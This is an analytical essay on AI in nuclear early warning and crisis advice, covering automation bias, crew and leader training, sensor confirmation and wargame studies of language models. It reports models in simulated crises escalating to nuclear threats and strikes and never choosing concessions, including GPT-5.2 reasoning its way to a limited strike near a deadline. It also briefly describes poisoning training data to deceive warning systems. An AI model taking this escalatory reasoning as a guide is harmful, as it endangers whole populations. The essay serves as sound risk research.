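In each round at West Point, the cadets saw an aircraft that was either friendly or hostile, and they had just practised telling the two apart with immediate feedback. No warning crew has ever seen a real nuclear missile attack, so crews get no feedback on whether they would recognise one. They can learn from false alarms, because they find out an alarm was false when no warheads arrive.

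People tend to miss things they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of targets people missed in laboratory searches rose from about 10% to 30–40% when researchers made the targets rare. Radiologists and airport screeners are also affected. The main reason is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target.

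Feedback can strengthen this expectation. If people repeatedly learn that they were right to report nothing, they become more reluctant to report anything. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes do the opposite, and include weaker examples of a category as it becomes rarer. So it is hard to predict from these experiments whether a crew would be too quick or too slow to believe that an attack is under way.

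Past warning crews had frequent practice in dismissing harmless detections. If AI removed most of these before officers saw them, the officers would have less work but also less practice. They might also come to assume that any alert that reached them was serious, which would make the remaining false alarms more convincing even though the evidence for them had not changed.

Another difference is the pressure of a real crisis. Shanahan expects short deadlines, ambiguity and extreme stress to increase automation bias. This is plausible, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that its effect may depend on the task. The cadets had only seconds to identify an aircraft but faced no consequences for a mistake, so their results cannot show how officers would behave if they thought missiles were about to destroy their country.

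### What crews would need to practise

Crews would first need to know how a particular program fails. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little. In a 2008 experiment described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with a program that detected and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the program could fail and told them to check it, but for half of the students it worked perfectly throughout training. When the program later missed a fault for the first time, 80% of that half missed it too.

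More specific information might work better. An officer could learn which natural events have caused false alarms in a detection program, which sensors it depends on and which kinds of launch were missing from its training data. Petrov was helped by knowing his satellite system's weaknesses. Showing such information at the moment of decision may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. Those who saw the AI's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so if all the models made the same mistake, bad advice could have received a reassuring rating.

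The evidence for drills with planted errors is better. The other students in the spacecraft experiment saw the program miss two of ten faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the test, only 18% of them failed to notice, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. By the second missed fault, the warned group did about as well because the first had taught them to check, but a nuclear crew might not get the chance to learn from a first failure.

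The benefit was limited to the kind of failure the students had practised. When the program later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the information they needed to prove it wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed faults. Warning drills would therefore need to include false launches, missed launches and wrong assessments of real launches. These results come from only 23 students tested soon after training, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

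Airport software already plants tests by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, then telling screeners who spot one that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version in which students searched for a letter T among many Ls. Adding test images with feedback helped them find more of the rare real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, students improved most on the kind that appeared more often in the tests.

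If instructors planted many realistic attacks in nuclear drills, crews might get better at recognising an attack but also more willing to believe a false alarm. Becker and colleagues did not find this side effect, but earlier researchers did when they added bursts of frequent targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Crews would need at least as much practice with convincing false alarms as with simulated attacks. Instructors would also have to run the drills on separate equipment, since a test scenario on live screens caused the 1979 alarm.

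The planted errors would also have to be realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that even airport test images sometimes contain visible flaws that could make them less effective. Airports can at least copy real weapons, while designers of nuclear drills have records of past false alarms and missile tests but no recording of a nuclear attack. They would have to invent the most important scenarios, and might overlook the same possibilities as the people who built the warning program.

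Finally, crews would need to practise without AI. In some drills, officers could examine the sensor data and write down their own judgement before seeing the program's assessment. The evidence that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance supports this exercise. In other drills, instructors could switch the program off, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research showing that automated information changes what people look at and makes them cross-check less often. Regular work without AI might preserve officers' habits of examining and cross-checking data, but it would help in a crisis only if they could still see the underlying data and had time to examine it.

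### Training leaders

A president would probably hear an officer's assessment without seeing the AI output behind it. Shanahan argues that leaders need to understand how AI contributed to the intelligence and recommendations they receive, and warns that they may not have time to ask in a real crisis. They would therefore have to learn beforehand which parts of a warning might come from AI, and practise asking whether anyone had reached the same conclusion without it. Exercises could include a confident briefing based on a planted error, to let leaders experience how persuasive such a briefing can be.

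The evidence for training leaders in this way is weak. Cadets, doctors and students made repeated decisions within a short period, whereas a president might face a single alarm months or years after an exercise. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A leader would also depend on the officers to say when they doubt the machine.

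## How AI advice changes the choices put to leaders

AI can advise on how to respond to attacks as well as detect them. The general commanding American forces in South Korea told reporters that he regularly asks ChatGPT for help with command decisions, according to the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). A person still makes the decision in such cases, but one speaker on a 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national security law, asked what it means to have a human in the loop if all of that person's information comes from AI.

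### How advice can steer a decision

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models how a country should respond after losing half of its nuclear weapons to an enemy's conventional strikes during a war.

A program advising a real leader on this choice would have to select what to report. It might put the lost weapons first and leave out signs that the enemy had been aiming at ordinary air bases. It would also have to express its uncertainty. "The enemy is trying to disarm us" and "there is a 60% chance that the enemy is trying to disarm us" could rest on the same evidence, but the first sounds like a much stronger reason to act.

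The list of options matters too. Jensen and colleagues offered the models five: take no action, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. All but the first escalate the conflict. They acknowledge that their lists leave out consulting allies, sending a private message and asking for more information. They kept the lists short to make the answers easier to compare. But military planners also give leaders a short list of prepared options, and a program that drafted one could leave out the same things.

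People can also start to match the pace of a fast AI system. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) says Israeli officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target proposed by Lavender, an AI program used in Gaza. The claim comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified.

An AI system's recommendation can make military sense and still be dangerous. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, gave Keating the example of an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. If the launch failed, an AI system managing the battle might pass the task to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. A strike from there could be very effective, but China might have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

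The same influence could be useful. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that highly capable AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to run out of control and where they can contain it. A program might also suggest a way out that exhausted officers had overlooked. Whether it would depends on how the models behave, which researchers have mostly studied by giving them fictional crises to handle.

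### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2024 raised concerns about using language models in military decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models act in simulated conflicts without human oversight, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

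In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

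On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved simultaneously, so each had to guess the other's move.

The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked these on a numerical scale that the models could not see. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that would make the action up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

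Commentators have interpreted the paper's 95% figure differently, partly because the paper uses it for two things. In 95% of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The paper also states that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. Its results for each model, shown below, are more informative.

| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
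|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. It counts every action that Payne ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats or warnings. In the last row, GPT-5.2's 14% comes from two games in which an accident turned a lesser choice into all-out war. Gemini's 7% comes from one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn.

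Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, some only symbolic, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took, returning their forces to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of their choices.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down in the simulations. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper Axios was covering, that figure is for 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. For actions at the level of a nuclear strike or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

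### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 reached "tactical use" in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

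Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time was not the only thing that changed. In one, the leader learned that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy the regime. But the mining contest threatened nobody's survival, which suggests that the deadline had its own effect.

A leader deciding whether to launch on warning faces a similar deadline. An AI adviser that had recommended restraint in every exercise might change its advice as the deadline approached. Testers would find this out only if their exercises included such a deadline.

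An adviser would also have to predict the enemy's behaviour. The models' predictions came close to the opponent's actual choice between 51% and 66% of the time, but some of the worst errors occurred near deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats and then held back, so Gemini predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. A human analyst might reasonably have made the same prediction from GPT-5.2's record, but that record was no longer a good guide when time ran out.

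### Whether the rules caused the escalation

Payne's rules gave the models good reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone crossed the nuclear threshold, which gave the models another reason to cross it. The models could see who was winning, though not the numerical values of their actions. Civilian deaths did not affect the score.

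The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the leader read that backing down would drive allies away, and in another that an opportunity to overtake a declining rival might not return, so it is not very surprising that no model made a concession. GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models.

The three models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, while the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

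In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest that an AI's goal may affect escalation more than the choice of model. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both. In the third, League and Dawson gave that side the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

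League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways: they had no set goals, and moves were described freely. The researchers do not know which difference mattered. But the main change between their second and third versions was the goal, so a goal may be enough to produce nuclear use even without a menu of moves. To separate the two factors, they propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times.

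Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause lies in the texts models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been published about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation if models trained on similar texts found ways out of League and Dawson's first two crises.

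Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between AI models as wargames, because such games show nothing about how people would handle a crisis. This is a good reason not to use them to predict wars, but it matters less for judging AI advice, since a government would need to know how a model behaves before relying on its advice.

If goals do drive escalation, the problem might be easier to fix than one that comes from the training data, because a government can change a system's instructions. Keating reports that some researchers have got less escalatory choices by rewording their prompts. But a military adviser would always have some objective, such as protecting an ally or preserving the country's forces. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, told Keating that an AI optimised for predefined goals could overlook opportunities to de-escalate even when it is working correctly.

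### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with no opponent and no winner. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 multiple-choice questions by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the scenarios. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and gave about 380,000 responses.

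In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. The table gives the escalation results, and its last two columns show how often a model recommended nuclear threats or use when advising the United States or North Korea.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Advising the US | Advising North Korea |
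|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% | 13% | 39% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% | 10% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% | 6% | 25% |
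| Qwen3 | 16% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% | 12% | 33% |

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached "tactical use" in 64% of Payne's games, but in the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to cross the threshold and Payne's category includes some threats. Even so, the gap is too large for either figure to describe the model's behaviour in general, so a government would have to test a system in the specific role it planned to give it.

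The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, at least one of a model's answers recommended a nuclear option and at least one recommended a non-nuclear option. The advice a leader received could therefore depend on which answer the model happened to produce. Staff could ask repeatedly and report the range of answers, but an official who favoured a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

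Consistent advice is not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often. Asking a model the same question many times does not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the answers closely and found that a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.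 They therefore do not call the differences bias.

American officials are more likely to ask a model what North Korea will do than what the country should do. The benchmark did not test such predictions. If a model's predictions followed the same pattern as the benchmark results, it might be more likely to classify an ambiguous move as a nuclear threat if North Korea made it than if another country did, and officials reading the assessment might not know why.

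Jensen and colleagues tested framing by adding one sentence stating that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations by three of the eight models: DeepSeek by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's recommendations rose significantly. These effects are modest, but they came from adding only two sentences. With some models, an official could make a nuclear option more likely to appear in the advice by mentioning it in the question.

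In research cited by Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

The multiple-choice format probably made the advice look cruder than it would be in practice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all subjects, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, all 14 "None of the above" answers recommended conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing did not allow.

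The benchmark also has no human results for comparison, so it is unclear how often experts would recommend a nuclear threat in the same scenarios, or whether they would give the same answer if asked five times. A rate of 8% or 23% therefore shows how the models differ from one another, but not whether any of them is more dangerous than a human adviser.

### Leaders with AI advisers

These studies test models alone, so they cannot show what leaders would do with the advice. A president might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or accept it because it came with a confident forecast. Advice could also influence a decision even if no one follows it. For example, a leader who rejects a nuclear strike at the top of a list of options might then see a nuclear threat as the moderate choice.

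The experiments on automation bias are only a partial guide, because they used tasks with known right answers. In a nuclear crisis, experts may disagree about the right response, so a leader would find it harder to recognise bad advice, and researchers would find it harder to count how often leaders followed it.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames from early 2023 that examined how people handle AI in a crisis. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, chose responses for a fictional country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups otherwise received identical information, and the rival followed a script in which it became steadily more aggressive.

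In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of measure. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But a test with 29 players could easily have missed a real difference, so that conclusion is too strong. The games tested how people react to a rival's AI, and they might react quite differently to recommendations from their own.

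In their discussions, the players wanted more surveillance of the region but feared that the rival's automated warning systems would mistake it for preparation to attack. The group that knew less about the rival's AI put more effort into diplomacy, partly to reduce its uncertainty. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting.

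In autumn 2025 Keating took part in a game run by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The players, who included political staffers and China specialists, acted as senior Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They had to advise the president whether to activate an AI system that would coordinate the defences of Chinese ships and work out the best response to an attack. The system had been 95% accurate in tests, but nobody had used it in combat.

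All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the scenario Keating's group played, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often real systems fail. The players' caution is more useful evidence, but only about whether people would let a machine decide to fire. People who would never allow that might still ask a machine what to do.

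*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes another game, held in December 2023, in which a human team and an AI team each responded to growing Chinese pressure on Taiwan. Like the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, this kind of game can show where people and models choose differently, but not how people's choices change when they receive a model's advice.

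Rautenbach proposes wargames that could measure the effect of AI advice directly. Researchers would simplify the rules enough to repeat a game dozens or hundreds of times, and would vary one feature, such as whether the players have AI decision support. They could also give every team the same intelligence but change how confidently the program's advice is worded, or whether its list of options includes a ceasefire. They would also have to vary the time allowed, because a leader with an hour can ask for better options, while one with six minutes probably has to choose from those already offered.

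## Checking a warning against independent sensors

Advice on how to respond to an attack assumes that the attack is real. American warning officers check this by comparing infrared satellite data with radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. AI could make each sensor more accurate, but it could also introduce the same fault into both, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence of a real attack.

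### What the two sensors detect

Satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, but ground radars track the missile only later, in the middle of its flight (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Satellites and radars also tend to fail for different reasons. The sunlight that caused a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983 would not have produced a radar echo, and the falling rocket that registered as a missile on an American radar in 1979 had no launch plume for a satellite to detect.

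A second infrared satellite gives weaker protection, because a fault in the software that processes infrared data could affect both satellites. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (2026), Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, examines a redacted STRATCOM instruction from 2011 and reports that STRATCOM wants "stereo" coverage of some regions, in which two satellites observe the same plume from different angles. Stereo coverage helps locate a missile and can expose a glint visible from only one direction.

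War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that if the detonation sensors recorded a flash at the end of an infrared track, it would be clear that a nuclear weapon had exploded. That confirmation would come too late for a president who wants to launch before impact.

Radar confirmation also takes time. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives older estimates of how long leaders would have to decide. In an attack by land-based missiles, an American president would have about 20 minutes under a policy of launch on warning and 15 under launch under attack, which acts on later evidence. In an attack from submarines, the best guess is about three minutes under the first policy and practically none under the second. The estimates for land-based missiles are longer than the often repeated 10 minutes, but they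 suggest that waiting for better evidence would use up around five minutes of the time to decide.

Waiting to check a warning appears to be worthwhile. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modelled the American warning sequence and found that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack, but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

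Accounts differ on how strictly the United States requires both sensors. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that an alert requires detections by at least two independent sensor systems. Hays thinks the president might be woken on infrared data alone, but this may concern a different stage of the process.

### What a second alarm adds

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way once a sensor has reported one. It uses the prior (the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensor), the detection rate (the share of real attacks that the sensor reports), and the false-alarm rate (how often the sensor reports an attack when there is none).

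Chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + ((1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the chance of an attack during some short period is one in a million. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a period without one. Over a billion periods, one sensor would detect about 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms. An alarm from one sensor would therefore mean only about a 0.1% chance of a real attack, even though the sensor is rarely wrong.

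That 0.1% then serves as the prior for the second sensor. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes this method for radar. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in about 1,000 periods out of a billion, and both will detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. Two alarms therefore mean about a 50% chance of a real attack.

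Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other sensor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together. These shared causes would produce 50,000 false double alarms in a billion periods, on top of about 900 that happen by coincidence. Only 980 double alarms would be real, so two alarms would mean only about a 2% chance of attack, and the second sensor would lose most of its value.

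### How expectation drives the answer

Even before any sensor reports an attack, officers in a crisis may believe that one is far more likely than usual. The table repeats the calculation with a prior of one in a thousand. It adds a case in which one sensor reports an attack but the other does not, even though it is working and should be able to detect the attack.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance of attack in calm times (prior one in a million) | Chance of attack in a crisis (prior one in a thousand) |
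|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 5% of false alarms share a cause | 2% | 95% |
| One alarm, other sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |

The sensors are equally good in both columns. With the shared fault, the same two alarms imply a 2% chance of attack in calm times and a 95% chance in a crisis, entirely because people's prior beliefs differ. Nobody can check those beliefs against a record of past attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study, warns that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. If the officers had overestimated the danger in the crisis a hundredfold, and the true prior was one in 100,000, the chance of attack after both alarms would have been about 16% instead of 95%.

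In the crisis shown in the last row, a silent sensor lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to 1%, whereas a second alarm would have raised it to near certainty. But silence is evidence only after any missiles would have come into the radar's view. A president who decides before then gives up the observation most likely to reveal a false alarm.

During the Cold War, American procedure formally counted the expectation of an attack as evidence of one. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair, a former missile officer, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough to produce that assessment. With the illustrative numbers, the chance of attack in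 that case is 50%, which is too low to justify high confidence.

NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor ahead of an attack. In a nuclear crisis, according to Blair, it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. This made some sense because an attacker would want to blind the sensors. But equipment also breaks down in a crisis, and under this rule, losing a sensor that could have checked a warning would have counted as evidence of attack. Russian procedures seem to loosen in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which radar data alone can support a "missile attack" signal, though possibly with stricter criteria and longer tracking.

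### How AI could give both sensors the same fault

AI could undermine this check most directly if one model combined infrared and radar data into a single assessment. The model might interpret an ambiguous radar track as a missile because the infrared data had already suggested a launch. Officers would then see two sensors in agreement, although the radar data alone would not have supported an alarm. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two independent types of sensor, works only if a command centre can tell which sensor each piece of data came from. It reports that Chinese experts have instead put speed and accuracy first by combining data from several sensors, and that this undermines the check.

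A fused assessment might also include more than sensor data. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. This information is relevant, but it belongs in the prior, and officers may count it twice. Suppose the program gives a 50% chance of attack after one alarm, having already allowed for the crisis. If an officer assumes this figure comes from the sensors alone and raises it because of the crisis, the estimate becomes about 99.9%, as if a second, independent alarm had sounded.

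Using a separate model for each sensor would avoid the problem of fusion, but the models could still share errors. If developers train both models on the same simulated attacks, both will inherit the simulation's assumptions. For example, the simulation might leave out a new commercial rocket that flies much like a missile. The infrared model could then misclassify the rocket's plume and the radar model its path, even though the satellite and the radar were both working perfectly.

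Warning systems already share equipment and software in ways that could spread an error. The STRATCOM instruction describes two warning networks, one for strategic attacks on the United States and its allies and one for shorter-range missiles in a war zone. The second, called theatre warning, accepts more false reports in exchange for speed because these missiles arrive quickly. Both networks use the same infrared satellites and control station, and Hayes warns that bad data or a cyberattack could therefore affect both. AI could add another link if engineers reused a detection model from theatre warning in strategic warning, because the model would keep its greater tolerance of false alarms unless they adjusted the threshold. Shanahan expects errors from flawed models to spread through connected systems in this way, particularly where people do not supervise them closely.

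### Deception

Unlike a chance fault, an adversary can choose a method that defeats both sensors at once. The physical method is to launch a rocket without a warhead, which would produce a real plume and radar track. Dual phenomenology offers no protection here because both sensors would correctly detect the rocket. Faking an attack by hundreds of missiles this way would be harder, and a country that did so would risk retaliation.

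Digital deception could be easier, because an intruder who altered the data after the two feeds had merged would need to break into only one system. Corrupted training data could have a similar effect months later, and Su and colleagues note that the resulting errors would be hard to recognise because AI systems are opaque. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to make it easier to insert false data into an enemy's systems than to detect it. His forecast may not hold, since defenders will also have AI.

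An enemy would rarely want to provoke a nuclear strike on itself, so it has more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one. Shaw and colleagues' interviewees also worried about campaigns to make a president doubt a genuine warning. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have more reason to create a false alarm. It is difficult to defend against both kinds of deception by adjusting a single threshold, because a model that requires more evidence before it reports an attack is less likely to report a faked attack but more likely to miss a hidden one.

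### The case for AI in early warning

According to Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted only people to authorise nuclear use, but it also recommended using AI to provide early warning, detect launches and combine sensor data. The two positions are consistent because better warning gives the person who decides a better chance of being right.

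AI could find signals too faint for existing software. A weak infrared trace and a weak radar return may each look like noise but together form a pattern that a model can recognise. AI could also compare a new event with a large library of past launches and harmless events to filter out false alarms from known causes, such as reflected sunlight. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a hypothetical algorithm that gives leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false. Such a tool could help an officer who suspects an error but has only a few minutes to explain why.

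The other main attraction of AI is that it could save time. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, provided that governments do not use the gain to speed up their response. Faster software would shorten the time between receiving data and assessing it, but a missile would still take just as long to rise above the radar's horizon. If an infrared model's very high confidence led officers not to wait for the radar, the time saved would come from skipping the second check.

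Long considers the added risk of false alarms "likely modest" compared with the risk in today's system, which is already highly automated. Comparing AI with the current system is right, since people tend to judge it against an ideal system that does not exist. But Long offers no test results. Shaw and colleagues found frequent support for AI in early warning among the 32 experts they interviewed, and Saltini and colleagues infer from official documents that AI will reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. These are informed expectations rather than measurements from a warning system. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, says the benefit depends on a better understanding of the risks.

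The earlier example shows why a measurement would have to establish whether the sensors' false alarms share a cause, as well as how often they occur. Suppose AI cut each sensor's false alarms by nine-tenths, to one in 10,000. If the remaining errors were independent, two alarms in calm times would mean a 99% chance of attack, up from 50%. If half the remaining false alarms had a shared cause, the chance would be only about 2%.

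That 2% is no worse than the figure for the original sensors when 5% of their false alarms had a shared cause. Whether AI would make two alarms more trustworthy therefore depends partly on how independent the existing sensors are, which the public record does not settle. A developer could truthfully report that AI had made each sensor ten times better at avoiding false alarms, even if the combined check were no better than before.

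### Training and testing without a real attack

Developers have plenty of data on missile launches. Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which operates the infrared satellites, typically records six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift and has recorded hundreds in a day during some recent wars, according to Hayes. A model could learn from these data what a plume looks like and how various missiles fly.

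No country has data from a large nuclear attack, which might involve hundreds of long-range missiles at once, along with jamming, cyberattacks and damage to sensors. Tests and regional wars reproduce only parts of this. Shaw and colleagues therefore expect developers to need synthetic data, which algorithms generate to represent events that have not happened. One of their interviewees stressed that developers must take great care when creating and validating such data for nuclear warning.

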